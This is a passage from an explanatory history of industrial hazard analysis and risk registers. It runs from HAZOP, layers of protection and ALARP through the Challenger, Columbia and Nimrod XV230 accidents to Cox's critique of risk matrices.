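The British government set up an Advisory Committee on Major Hazards. Its work led to rules requiring companies to notify the authorities of large stocks of dangerous substances. These rules were forerunners of Europe's Seveso Directive and Britain's present major-hazard regulations. The Health and Safety at Work Act dates from 1974, but it owed more to a committee that had reported in 1972.

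Kletz drew a different lesson from Flixborough. The plant's process was inefficient, so it had to hold a great deal of cyclohexane to make a modest amount of product, and this made the explosion larger. In a 1978 article, "What You Don't Have, Can't Leak", he argued that plants should hold smaller quantities of dangerous material. This is hazard removal through design, which the US military ranks first among safeguards, but a HAZOP of a finished drawing comes rather late for such a change.

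### Frequency as a number

A HAZOP team judges from experience whether a deviation is likely enough to matter. That is difficult for accidents so rare that nobody on the team has seen one, and the nuclear industry had to make such judgements from the start. Its regulators at first asked designers to protect against the "maximum credible accident" and disregard anything worse. In 1967 F. R. Farmer, of the UK Atomic Energy Authority, objected that no logical line separates credible accidents from incredible ones, since even an improbable failure, such as a pipe breaking, can still happen.

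Farmer proposed a graph with the amount of radioactive iodine released on the horizontal axis and how often a release of that size might occur on the vertical axis. Both axes go up in multiples of ten, and a line slopes down to the right. Designers plot each accident they can think of as a point, and they need to change the reactor if any point is above the line.

Farmer gave the line a slope of about −1.5, so a release ten times larger must be about 32 times rarer, and one a hundred times larger must be a thousand times rarer. With a slope of −1, a release ten times larger would have to be only ten times rarer, and the product of size and frequency would be the same everywhere on the line. Farmer thus demanded more caution about one large accident than about many small ones that release the same total. The boundaries in a risk matrix are a coarse, stepped version of Farmer's line, but designers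 rarely state the slope they intended.

A company can use its own records to check the part of the line that covers minor leaks. Severe accidents are the reason for drawing the line, but they are too rare to check this way, so the company must calculate their frequency from more common events.

### Layers of protection

The chemical industry's simplest way of doing this is layer of protection analysis. Companies developed it in the 1990s, and the Center for Chemical Process Safety, an American industry body, published the standard guide in 2001. Crawley points out that a well-kept HAZOP record is a useful starting point, since it lists the cause, the consequence and the safeguards. The analyst takes one cause and one consequence, writes down how often the cause occurs, and multiplies that frequency by the probability that each safeguard fails when needed.

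A hypothetical distillation column releases flammable liquid if it overfills. An automatic controller regulates the level, and such controllers fail about once in ten years, or 0.1 times a year. An alarm then prompts the operator to stop the feed, but 1 time in 10 the alarm fails or the operator does not act in time. A separate trip automatically shuts the feed valve when the level gets too high, and it fails 1 time in 100.

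0.1 per year × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

The column should therefore overfill about once in 10,000 years. If the company's target were once in 100,000 years, it would need another safeguard that fails no more than 1 time in 10.

The figure for the trip depends on how often it is tested. A failed trip looks the same as a working one that has not been needed, so the fault stays hidden until someone tests it. Suppose that such a fault develops once in 50 years and technicians test the trip every year. Each fault stays hidden for half a year on average, so the trip is out of action for half a year in every 50, or 1 per cent of the time. Testing every two years instead doubles the figure to 2 per cent and also doubles the accident frequency. A register that lists "high-level trip" without its test interval therefore omits information needed to calculate the figure.

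As with the rocket launcher, the multiplication holds only if the failures are independent. The New South Wales Department of Planning warns that the failure of a single input/output card, which connects instruments to a control computer, can disable several control and information channels at once. Suppose that the column's alarm and trip share such a card, and that the card causes half of the trip's failures. The card then disables both safeguards 1 time in 200. Including the small chance that they fail separately, the probability that both fail is about 0.0055, compared with the 0.001 given by multiplication. The alarm still fails 1 time in 10 and the trip 1 time in 100, so testing each separately would not reveal the problem.

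A shared level sensor is much worse. If the sensor sticks at a low reading, the controller keeps adding liquid, and the same fault stops the alarm and the trip from responding to the overfilling. Suppose the sensor accounts for half of the controller's faults.

| Arrangement | Overfilling per year | Roughly once in |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm and trip independent | 0.0001 | 10,000 years |
| Alarm and trip share a card | 0.00055 | 1,800 years |
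| Controller, alarm and trip share a sensor | 0.05 | 20 years |

The fictional team in the New South Wales study asks for a high-level alarm that is independent of the level controller, because it has just recorded a fault in that controller as the cause of the high level. It does not insist on independence for the low-level alarm, because a low level would not be dangerous.

Operators can also destroy a safeguard's independence without changing the design. On Crawley's platform, the tank that collapsed had an unreliable level controller, so the staff let the overflow pipe control the level instead. The overflow was meant to protect the tank if the controller failed. Once the staff relied on it to control the level, nothing protected the tank if the overflow was inadequate, though a register might well have still listed the overflow as a safeguard.

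### ALARP

Under British law, whether a risk of once in 10,000 years is acceptable depends on a comparison of the risk with the cost of reducing it. This test dates from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when the unsupported side of an underground roadway fell on him. The law required the Coal Board to make its roads secure unless it was not reasonably practicable to do so, and the Board argued that it could not afford to shore up every road in every mine.

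The Court of Appeal found for the miner's widow. Lord Justice Asquith explained that "reasonably practicable" is a narrower term than "physically possible". An employer must weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it, and may omit a precaution only if these are grossly disproportionate to the risk. The employer must make that comparison before the accident and must prove the disproportion. Parliament used the same words in the 1974 Act, and the ALARP test takes its name from them.

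In the earlier example, the column overfills once in 10,000 years. A further safeguard that fails 1 time in 10 would cut that frequency by 0.00009 a year. If each accident would kill four people, the safeguard would save 0.00009 × 25 × 4 = 0.009 lives over 25 years. If the company values preventing a death at £2 million, the benefit is worth £18,000. The company must buy the safeguard if it costs £15,000. At £40,000 it costs about twice the benefit, which is hardly gross disproportion, so the company should probably still buy it. If it costs £2 million, the company can refuse. No statute sets the point between these at which the disproportion becomes gross.

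Any mistake in the previous calculation carries over into this one. If the controller, alarm and trip share a sensor, giving the alarm and trip their own sensor would save about five lives over the same period, worth £10 million. An analyst who overlooked the shared sensor would believe the column was already at 0.0001 a year and might well reject the second sensor as poor value.

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the Health and Safety Executive, Britain's safety regulator, suggested that a risk of death above 1 in 1,000 a year for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, is normally unacceptable whatever the cost of reducing it. It generally regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. Between these limits, a risk is tolerable only if it has been made as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

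In the US military system, the official who signs therefore asks which cell of the matrix the risk falls in. Under the British ALARP approach, the duty holder also has to ask what else could be done and why nobody has done it, and a cheap safeguard can be compulsory even where the matrix rating is "Low".

### Piper Alpha and the offshore safety case

On 6 July 1988 gas condensate, a light and very flammable liquid, leaked and exploded on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform that Occidental operated. The fires that followed killed 167 people. During the day, workers had taken a relief valve off one of two condensate pumps for maintenance and closed the open pipe with a metal plate. When the other pump stopped that evening, the night shift started the first one. They knew that it was due for maintenance, but not that its relief valve was missing. The valve's paperwork was separate from the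 pump's, and the information had not reached the control room.

The diesel pumps that supplied water for fighting fires were also unavailable that day. They could start automatically, but the crew had switched them to manual to avoid sucking in divers working near the intakes, and after the explosion nobody could reach the controls. An analyst who had counted the pumps as a layer of protection would have been wrong that day, although the assumption held on most days.

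HAZOP had already reached the offshore industry, in the late 1970s by Crawley's account. Engineers later developed a variant for the layout of platforms, where one fire can block the escape route as well as damage the equipment. But each operator still had no duty to set out its hazards, safeguards and management in a single argument that someone else would examine. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry, recommended such a duty in 1990, and the government made it law in regulations of 1992.

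Under those regulations an operator had to write a safety case for each installation. The operator had to show that it had identified the hazards that could cause a major accident, evaluated the risks and reduced them as far as was reasonably practicable. It also had to show that its management system was adequate and that people would have somewhere to shelter while they waited to escape. The Health and Safety Executive had to accept the safety case before the installation could operate. As in the MOD's safety cases, a hazard register might supply much of the evidence, but the operator still had to supply the argument.

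### The US rule of 1992

After an explosion at a Phillips plant in Pasadena, Texas, killed 23 people in 1989, Congress told the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to regulate chemical processes. OSHA issued its process safety management standard in February 1992. It applies to sites that hold more than specified quantities of dangerous chemicals and requires employers to analyse the hazards of each process with HAZOP, FMEA, fault trees or another suitable method.

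OSHA was equally concerned with follow-up, and requires employers to have a system for addressing the team's findings promptly. They must resolve each recommendation in good time, document how they did so, write a schedule for the work and tell the employees it affects. They must update the analysis at least every five years and keep all analyses, with the documented resolutions, for the life of the process. A separate part of the standard requires them to manage changes to equipment and procedures, a need that Flixborough had shown.

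OSHA's guidance lets an employer resolve a recommendation by rejecting it in writing if, for instance, the team got its facts wrong, another measure would protect people equally well, or the proposal is not feasible. The fictional refinery's decision against a backup water supply would satisfy this guidance if someone kept the analysis.

Crawley's history explains why such a rule was necessary. By the 1980s, he writes, many in the industry saw the HAZOP as compulsory but no longer felt obliged to finish it or record what became of the actions. He still found signs of this in 2018, and reminded companies that a list of unfinished actions could come out in legal proceedings after an accident. The rule gives a company a strong reason to close every entry, but less reason to close each one well, since an inspector can check that a resolution exists far more easily than judge whether it was wise.

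### One register for a power company

By the 2010s a large company might have HAZOP worksheets, maintenance databases, accident reports and financial risk reports, all kept by different people. ESB, Ireland's main electricity company, tried to combine these records for its power stations in a risk register. Balfe, Leva and colleagues (2014), in *Safety Risk Registers*, describe the first phase of this work, a series of workshops with station staff and corporate specialists. Two of the four co-authors were ESB employees. The paper reports problems in designing the register but does not assess whether it made the stations safer.

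They began with a quiz on the difference between a hazard and a risk, because even staff who worked on safety confused the two. They then had to decide whose loss counted. When a transformer fails, the station that owns it cannot sell electricity, which is serious for that station. The company may make up the shortfall elsewhere and lose little, and the stations that fill the gap earn more. The station, the company and the other stations could therefore each rate the same event differently in good faith.

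ESB wanted the register to help it decide where to invest, and Balfe and colleagues recognised that this gives each station an incentive to exaggerate its risks to secure funds. They proposed clear guidance on rating risks and a review by specialists who could compare stations across the company. The review should catch a station whose ratings are out of line with the rest, but it would be less effective if all the stations exaggerated.

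If financial loss were the only criterion, most of the budget would go to the largest stations. The team therefore drew up five scales of loss, each with five levels, and intended a given level to be about equally bad on every scale.

| Level | Safety | Environment | Financial | Technical performance | Reputation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor injury | Minor impact | Under €1m | €10,000 repair; outage under 24 hours | Informal or local complaint |
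| 2 | Injury with 1–2 days lost | Moderate, short impact | Over €1m | €75,000 repair; outage under a week | Formal complaint to the company |
| 3 | Serious injury | Significant impact; minor licence breach | Over €5m | €100,000 repair; shutdown over 24 hours | Local media coverage or regulator's complaint |
| 4 | One death, permanent incapacity or multiple health effects | Significant long-term impact; temporary shutdown | Over €20m | €1m repair; shutdown over a week | National coverage or formal inspection |
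| 5 | More than one death | Major permanent damage; long-term shutdown | Over €100m | €50m repair; shutdown over a week | International coverage |

The levels do not match across the scales as well as the team hoped. A repair that costs €2 million and shuts a unit for more than a week is level 4 for technical performance, the same level as a death, but €2 million is only level 2 on the financial scale. A station seeking funds could therefore use the technical scale to get a higher rating. The team called these scales initial and expected to revise them. It also set out to create a single frequency scale for the whole business, but the paper gives none. Without one, stations could agree on an accident's severity and still rank it differently.

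The register was to cover ten categories of hazard, from turbines and leaks to bullying, contractor costs and project management. The Australian Institute of Health and Safety's *Managing Process Safety* (2019) observes that in many process accidents managers had failed to distinguish process safety from ordinary occupational safety. A list that ranks slips and staff costs beside a boiler explosion could encourage that confusion, unless readers can separate the categories again. Separating them matters most near the top of the company, where people see only a selection of the risks. ESB (2013) described a framework in which business units assess their own risks, an executive forum considers those of the whole company, and a board committee monitors the total.

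The hardest problem was keeping the register current. ESB's existing reports described the risks at one moment and did not reflect short-term changes such as extreme weather, a newly discovered type of equipment fault or the findings of an incident investigation. The data on such changes was in purpose-built databases, spreadsheets, word-processor files and intranet pages, which ESB had set up for other uses and could not always alter. Transferring the data automatically would save staff some typing but might bring in entries that were incomplete or in the wrong format. If people had to correct these by hand, they would be doing extra work for a register that might be of no use to them.

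Balfe and colleagues recommended rating the quality of every possible data source, working out what each would cost to improve, and keeping manual entry to a minimum. They also cited earlier research warning that registers can become a box-ticking exercise when the people who fill them in cannot influence the risks. In *Risk Registers Structuring Data Collection to Develop Risk Intelligence*, Leva, Balfe and colleagues later reported on putting the company-wide register into use. They thought some areas still needed development, including adding up risks across the business and checking that the safeguards listed in the register were under control.

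## Challenger, Columbia and Nimrod: accidents from recorded hazards, 1986 to 2009

ESB's hardest problem was keeping its register current. But a hazard can sit in a record for years, with signatures beside it, and still cause an accident. NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 and the shuttle Columbia in 2003, and the Royal Air Force lost the patrol aircraft Nimrod XV230 to a fire over Afghanistan in 2006. The three accidents killed 28 people. In each case, people had recorded the hazard, or the damage it was doing, well before the last flight. Official investigators could therefore use the paperwork to establish who had known what.

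### NASA's critical items list

NASA gave each shuttle component a criticality code based on what would happen if the component failed. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident listed five codes in its June 1986 report.

| Code | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Loss of life or vehicle if the component fails |
| 1R | Redundant components; loss of life or vehicle if both fail |
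| 2 | Loss of the mission if the component fails |
| 2R | Redundant components; loss of the mission if both fail |
| 3 | Everything else |

The codes covered severity and backups but not likelihood. Analysts assumed the most adverse conditions, so they gave a part that could destroy the shuttle a 1 whether they expected it to fail on every tenth flight or never. Managers could use the codes to see which parts mattered most, but not which were getting worse.

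A 1977 programme rule required every subsystem to be at least "fail-safe", meaning that it could suffer a failure and still end the mission successfully. A Criticality 1 part did not meet this requirement and could fly only under a waiver. Engineers supported the waiver with a "rationale for retention", their written reasons for keeping the part as it was. A waiver was much like a risk acceptance in a US military hazard log, but without an estimate of how likely the accident was. The fail-safe requirement exempted primary structure, pressure vessels, and the thermal protection that kept re-entry heat out of the airframe.

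### The booster joint, 1977 to 1983

Each of the shuttle's two solid rocket boosters had a steel case made of four stacked sections. Two rubber O-rings ran around each joint to keep the hot gas in, and the second was meant to seal the joint if the first failed.

In 1977 the contractor, Morton Thiokol, tested a booster case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a burning motor. The engineers expected the pressure to close the joint, but the joint opened by up to 52 thousandths of an inch, which reduced the squeeze on the O-rings. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, reported that leaving the design unchanged was unacceptable. He then drafted memos in 1978 and 1979, both signed by his branch chief. The Presidential Commission found no reply to either, and Thiokol apparently never received copies.

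The joint went on the critical items list on 24 November 1980 as 1R, the code for a part with a working backup. But according to the entry, nobody knew whether the second ring would reseal if the first failed after the motor had reached 40 per cent of its maximum pressure. Arnold Aldrich, who later managed the shuttle programme, told the Commission that he would call an entry with that wording a 1 rather than a 1R. Anyone who sorted the list by code would have wrongly grouped the joint with parts that had a working backup.

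On the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded a primary O-ring to a depth of 0.053 inches. Marshall did not give the damage a tracking number, and nobody reported it at the top-level review before the third flight.

After more tests in 1982, Marshall's managers accepted that they could not rely on the second ring once the joint had opened, and on 17 December they changed the code to 1. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, wrote the rationale for retention, which relied partly on the good record of the Air Force's Titan III booster and its single O-ring. The comparison was weak because the insulation of neighbouring sections fitted tightly together in the Titan joint, so the ring did not have to bear most of the gas pressure. The shuttle's joint had only putty in front of the rings.

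Michael Weeks, an official at NASA headquarters, approved the waiver on 28 March 1983, and the sixth flight lifted off on 4 April. Two NASA managers told the Commission that he approved it so that this flight could go ahead. Weeks denied this, saying that he had relied on a committee's 1980 review and that people in the programme considered the boosters one of their smallest worries. The same committee had asked for a burst test with one O-ring removed, but NASA had replied that its existing and planned tests were enough.

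Correcting the code did little to change what people believed. Several managers at Marshall still thought the second ring would work unless the parts had the worst possible combination of dimensions. They may have had grounds for this, but nobody wrote the condition into the entry or the waiver, where other engineers could have challenged it. Some tracking documents at Thiokol and Marshall still listed the code as 1R long after the change.

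### Seven waived constraints

The tenth flight, in February 1984, returned with a charred ring in one of the field joints between sections of the case. Marshall's problem report concluded that this was no constraint on future launches. Thiokol had calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of rubber, and a laboratory ring with 0.095 inches missing still held pressure. The margin was 0.005 inches, and the calculation assumed that the ring had already sealed.

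The test of the rings was probably making the hazard worse. Technicians tested each joint by blowing air between its two rings. The air could push holes through the putty, and hot gas could later stream through a hole onto the first ring. At low pressure the putty could hold the air by itself and hide a faulty ring, so Thiokol recommended a higher pressure and NASA agreed. For the nozzle joint, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 per cent when the test used 50 pounds per square inch to 56 per cent at 100 pounds and 88 per cent at 200. Lawrence Mulloy, Marshall's booster manager, agreed in testimony that the test was one cause of the holes.

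A flight in January 1985 had the coldest joints so far, at 53°F (12°C). Hot gas passed the first ring in two field joints and heated the second ring in one of them. Thiokol told Marshall that cold made such leakage more likely, but that the condition was "not desirable" but "acceptable". Nobody mentioned temperature at the headquarters review on 21 February. The presentation gave "redundancy" as part of the justification for flying, although NASA had withdrawn that claim from the critical items list 26 months earlier.

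In June technicians took apart a nozzle joint from an April flight and found that its first ring had never sealed. Gas had removed 0.171 inches of rubber, nearly twice Thiokol's maximum, and had begun to erode the second ring. Mulloy placed a "launch constraint" on the problem. Under Marshall's rules, the constraint was supposed to stay in place until somebody had resolved the problem or shown that it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy waived it for seven flights in a row, including Challenger's last. He told the Presidential Commission that he understood a constraint to mean presenting the latest observations at the readiness review and checking that they were still within past experience.

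The constraint came from damage to the nozzle joint, and the report that tracked the field joints listed no similar constraint. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, pointed out to Mulloy that if Thiokol's calculation had failed for one kind of joint, it was suspect for the other. NASA's rules required Marshall to report launch constraints to the next level of management, but managers there and at headquarters apparently did not know about this one.

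A booster joint has to seal in a fraction of a second. Thiokol had measured how quickly a squeezed O-ring springs back when the surfaces around it move apart. At 100°F the ring kept contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers stopped the test.

NASA's flight records also linked cold to problems in the joints. In the Commission's table, four flights before Challenger's last had joints colder than 65°F, and all four had erosion or signs of hot gas in a field joint. Three of the 19 warmer flights whose boosters were recovered had the same problems. The stronger leak check cannot account for the whole difference, because among flights whose field joints had the 200-pound check, the problems appeared on all four cold flights but only two of the eleven warm ones. The numbers are small, and the last of the cold flights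 took place only sixteen days before Challenger's. Still, the analysis of the second ring in 1982 and 1983 had considered only the dimensions of the hardware, and nobody set a temperature limit for the joint in response to the later findings on cold.

Roger Boisjoly, a Thiokol engineer, warned his vice-president on 31 July 1985 that a field joint could fail in the same way as the nozzle joint, and that people would die if it did. A briefing at NASA headquarters on 19 August described the lack of a good second seal in the field joint as "most critical", but concluded that it was safe to continue flying if every joint passed the 200-pound leak check.

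Challenger lifted off on 28 January 1986 with its joints at 31°F, just below freezing. A field joint in the right-hand booster leaked, and the shuttle broke up 73 seconds into the flight, killing all seven people on board.

John Young, the head of the astronaut office, called the joint "the secret seal" because nobody he knew had heard of the problem. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, said he would have insisted on a new design in 1982 if he had known that the second ring was no longer a backup. Four other senior officials, including Aldrich, had not heard that Thiokol was concerned about cold. They all testified after the accident, when they had reason to stress what they had not known. But their testimony fits the documents, since the February 1985 presentation at headquarters did not mention temperature.

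The Commission asked NASA to review its risk assessment and called for an outside panel to audit that review. The resulting report, the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), examined NASA's hazard analyses as well as its FMEA tables and critical items list. This scope was sensible because NASA had analysed the joint as a component with a backup, while the danger came from a combination of cold rubber, a moving joint and holes in the putty.

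### Columbia: foam as a repair job

Insulating foam covered the shuttle's external tank, which carried the liquid fuel for the main engines. NASA required that the tank shed no debris and that nothing significant hit the orbiter, the part that carried the crew. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), debris struck Columbia on its first flight, in April 1981, and more than 300 tiles needed replacing. Engineers later said they would have had difficulty clearing Columbia to fly if they had known how much debris the tank would shed.

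NASA kept the requirement and went on flying tanks that did not meet it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later noted, with some irony, that in 1986 Aldrich had mentioned a contractor's concerns about foam to the Challenger inquiry to illustrate how well the programme managed its risks. The findings that NASA later matched to the Board's recommendations include that foam came off on almost all flights and that the agency did not fully understand why, so its engineers could not predict how large the next piece would be or where it would hit.

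Technicians repaired the tiles after each landing, so foam damage came to look like a maintenance problem. NASA called it a "turnaround" issue, meaning it affected how soon the orbiter could fly again. Each safe return seemed to confirm this view. *Columbia Accident Investigation Board Report Excerpts* describes managers under schedule pressure who increasingly accepted substandard performance because earlier flights had succeeded despite it.

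The safety record was weaker evidence than it looked. Suppose each flight had a 1-in-100 chance of losing enough foam, in the wrong place, to destroy the orbiter. NASA would still have had about a one-in-three chance of completing 110 flights without such an accident (0.99^110 ≈ 0.33). NASA therefore could not tell from a long run of safe landings whether the hazard was tolerable or would probably destroy an orbiter within the life of the programme.

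In October 2002 a piece of foam broke off near a strut joining the tank to the orbiter and hit a booster. Managers gave the tank's engineers an action to study the cause, but did not class the event as an in-flight anomaly, which would have required them to deal with it before flying again. Two more shuttles lifted off before the answer was due, the second of them Columbia, on 16 January 2003. Foam from the same area struck Columbia's left wing about 82 seconds after lift-off. Engineers asked for pictures of the wing in orbit, but the managers, who still regarded foam as a maintenance matter, did not obtain them. On 1 February hot gas entered the damaged wing during re-entry, and the seven astronauts died.

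NASA had exempted the thermal protection, among other things, from the fail-safe rule in 1977, and the broken wing panel had no backup. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board reported that Ride, who served on both inquiries, saw "echoes" of Challenger. In both cases NASA had kept flying with a known defect, and managers had gone ahead despite their engineers' concerns. The Board had expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA after the reforms of 1986, but it said safety staff had often accepted critical risks without numbers or a reasoned argument to support them.

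### Hazard H73 on the Nimrod

Britain's military had a more formal system. Defence Standard 00-56, the Ministry of Defence's safety standard for equipment, required a hazard log with much the same contents as the ministry asks for today. The Nimrod's log was in a database called Cassandra. From September 2002, regulations also required a safety case for military aircraft, which Britain already required for offshore platforms.

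Under Ministry of Defence guidance, a safety case begins with the concept for a new system and develops along with the design. Nimrod XV230 entered service in 1969, so its safety case was more than thirty years late. The people who wrote it had to work back from old drawings and an aircraft that others had since modified.

Hazard H73 concerned a duct that carried hot air from the engines through the lower fuselage, beside a fuel tank. The surrounding bay was supposed to stay dry, but fuel could enter it from a leaking coupling or an overflow during in-flight refuelling. The duct reached about 400 degrees and could ignite fuel that touched an exposed part. The crew could not reach the bay, which had no fire suppression system.

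Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the independent inquiry that produced *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Its executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, traces the hazard to three design decisions, each later one making the earlier ones more dangerous. Hawker Siddeley fitted a hot duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added another for an air-conditioning unit in about 1979, and a permanent refuelling system in about 1989.

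Most of the wreckage disappeared in Afghanistan, so the source of the fuel is uncertain. Haddon-Cave thought an overflow during refuelling was most likely and a leaking coupling next most likely, while the coroner reached a different conclusion. The dispute matters less for the hazard log, because the fuel ignited on the hot duct in either case. The duct was hot in normal operation, so a single failure, an escape of fuel, was enough to start a fire.

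Three organisations worked on the safety case between 2001 and 2005. BAE Systems, the manufacturer's successor, identified and assessed the hazards in the first two phases. The MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third phase, and QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified". H73 was in both groups, so the percentages cannot be added. An unclassified hazard has no place on a risk matrix, so nobody can tell from its rating how senior an official must accept it.

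The project team later rated the risk from H73 "Tolerable", which in Haddon-Cave's view it plainly was not. According to a BBC report copied into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, the team's leader, George Baber, told the inquest that an assessment meeting in August 2004 had graded the hazard's likelihood as "improbable" and that it should have been graded higher. His account is hard to reconcile exactly with the Review, in which the hazard was still unclassified when BAE Systems handed over its work.

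The team had little evidence that the likelihood was low. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, the Review's thirteenth chapter, criticises the fact that no one monitored trends in fuel leaks or analysed past duct failures. Leaks had been familiar on the Nimrod since the 1970s. In November 2004, while work on the safety case was still under way, the air-conditioning duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured, which was a good reason to look at H73 again.

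### Who signed and what they had read

BAE Systems presented its work as complete at handover meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave concluded that the company had deliberately not told its customer how many hazards remained open or unclassified. The project team signed off the work without reading the reports carefully. QinetiQ also signed, although nobody there had read any of the reports, according to the summary on Parallel Project Training's site. Both organisations therefore relied on BAE Systems' word, and their signatures did not independently confirm the work.

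The Review named or criticised eight people in the three organisations and also criticised two of the ministry's former logistics chiefs. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* describes the pressure on them. The ministry wanted to cut the logistics organisation's output costs by 20 per cent in about five years, and reorganised repeatedly while demand for the Nimrod grew in Iraq and Afghanistan. It also removed a senior tier from the chain of officials responsible for airworthiness. A review team had warned in 1998 that the Nimrod force was short of staff and experience, but its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

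Baber told the inquiry that his superiors had at times failed to supervise him and that he had felt "abandoned" when the tier above him disappeared. Haddon-Cave accepted such pressures as a partial explanation for the failures of Baber and his colleague Michael Eagles, but not as an excuse.

Other objections came from a campaigner on military airworthiness. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)* argues that Haddon-Cave was wrong to date the decline from 1998, because earlier audits had already reported it. *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, from the same campaign, defends General Sir Sam Cowan, one of the logistics chiefs. It contrasts his savings of 20 per cent over four years with three consecutive cuts of 28 per cent to the direct airworthiness budget from 1991. If those figures are right, the cuts left little more than a third of that budget. This would be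 a serious criticism of how the Review divided the blame among senior officers, but it would not change the account of H73, which depends on what three organisations wrote and signed after 2001.

The Review also lacked the statutory powers of a public inquiry, sat in ministry buildings and borrowed some ministry staff. Pennington mentions all this in *Normalisation of Deviance* but thinks the Review's conclusions, and its readiness to name people, leave no doubt about its independence.

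### "Paper safety"

Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, used the phrase "paper safety" for a culture in which producing documents had replaced making equipment safe. He thought safety cases had themselves become dangerous because they reassured people. The Nimrod's safety case took four years and cost several hundred thousand pounds, but very few of the people who flew and maintained the aircraft at RAF Kinloss, its home base, knew the safety case existed.

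He attributed much of this to the assumption that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for thirty years. Those involved therefore treated the safety case as a way of documenting that it was safe. NASA had reasoned similarly about foam. Someone who already believes that an aircraft is safe will see an open log entry as unfinished paperwork rather than as a possible cause of the next accident.

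Several of the dozen faults that Haddon-Cave found in military safety cases apply directly to hazard logs. Writers gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones, so the important entries were hard to find. They assessed old aircraft as designed, leaving out wear and later maintenance problems. Auditors checked that people had followed the process, but rarely whether the analysis was right. Haddon-Cave also endorsed a warning from Tim Kelly, a safety researcher at York, about diagrams in which the writer claims that all identified hazards have been acceptably mitigated and refers the reader to the hazard log. The log may not support that claim, and the Nimrod's would not have.

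Lord Cullen had already heard similar complaints in his inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash of 1999, where a former railway inspector testified that auditors tended to follow paper trails without checking what happened in practice. Haddon-Cave still recommended keeping safety cases, which he considered invaluable when used properly.

### Four failures and their remedies

The three accidents involved different failures of the record, and a remedy for one would not necessarily have helped with another.

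| Failure | Example | A check that might have exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong rating | The joint coded 1R in 1980; H73 rated "Tolerable" | Compare the rating with the entry's text and the maintenance records |
| Unfinished entry | H73 still open and unclassified at handover | Sort the log by status before signing |
| Routine waiver | The O-ring launch constraint, waived for seven flights | Count the previous waivers and ask what has changed |
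| Evidence that never reached the person deciding | The effect of cold on the O-rings | Ask the engineers what the presentation leaves out |

An unfinished entry is the easiest of these to find. Someone with no knowledge of aircraft could have counted the open hazards in the Nimrod's log. Finding a wrong rating takes someone who knows the equipment, because the entry looks complete. For this reason Haddon-Cave wanted operators and maintenance crews to have a major role in writing the record. He also wanted one concise case for each type of aircraft, supported by one risk register, so that a serious hazard would be harder to overlook.

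By 1983 the shuttle's booster joint was correctly rated and its waiver was signed, but the people who approved the waiver were also responsible for launching flights. The Columbia board wanted to take waiver decisions away from people in that position. In the summary published by Spaceflight Now, it recommends an independent technical authority with complete control over the programme's requirements and waivers. Such an authority could refuse a waiver without being responsible for the launch schedule, though it would still depend on engineers to report problems such as the effect of cold on the joint.

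The last failure is the hardest to correct by improving the form. NASA already required launch constraints to be reported to the next level of management, but Marshall did not follow that rule. Thiokol's engineers had measured the effect of cold on the joint and reported it to Marshall, but a headquarters manager who looked up the joint's criticality code in January 1986 would have learned only that its failure could destroy the shuttle.

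The British government accepted that mistakes had been made, and the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, apologised on behalf of the Ministry of Defence and the RAF on 28 October 2009, the day the Review appeared. The ministry then set up the Military Aviation Authority to regulate military flying independently. Defence Equipment & Support, the ministry's purchasing and support organisation, counts this among the Review's most significant results. The authority's manual on safety cases, *MASSC Issue 3*, uses the Nimrod as an example in its chapter on common pitfalls. Haddon-Cave had recommended renaming the safety case the "Risk Case", to remind writers that their task was to manage risk and not to assume safety, but the manual still uses the term "safety case".

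## Research on whether matrices and registers work, 2004 to 2026

The ratings of the shuttle's booster joint and the Nimrod's hot-air duct were wrong because people had misjudged or overlooked the evidence. But a matrix can rank hazards in the wrong order even when a team has estimated every severity and likelihood correctly. The risk analyst Tony Cox examined the mathematics behind this in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). He observed that military and national standards had encouraged many organisations to adopt matrices, although little rigorous research had tested whether they improve decisions.

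### Cox's three conditions

Cox compared matrix ratings with a numerical measure of risk, usually likelihood multiplied by severity. If both scales run from 0 to 1, a hazard with likelihood 0.8 and severity 0.25 has the same risk, 0.2, as one with likelihood 0.25 and severity 0.8. On a graph of likelihood against severity, hazards with a risk of 0.2 lie on a curve that slopes down to the right. The lines between the cells of a matrix are horizontal or vertical, so the curve cuts across cells, and no choice of colours can make every rating agree with the risk.

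Cox therefore asked what a matrix could still guarantee. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post that explains the proofs, gives his three conditions for a matrix with red cells for the highest risks, green for the lowest and other colours in between:

- Weak consistency: every hazard in a red cell has a higher risk than every hazard in a green cell.
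- Betweenness: a hazard that grows steadily more likely and more severe cannot jump from green to red without passing through an intermediate colour.
- Consistent colouring: hazards of equal risk have the same colour. A grid cannot achieve this everywhere, so Cox required it, approximately, only for red and green.

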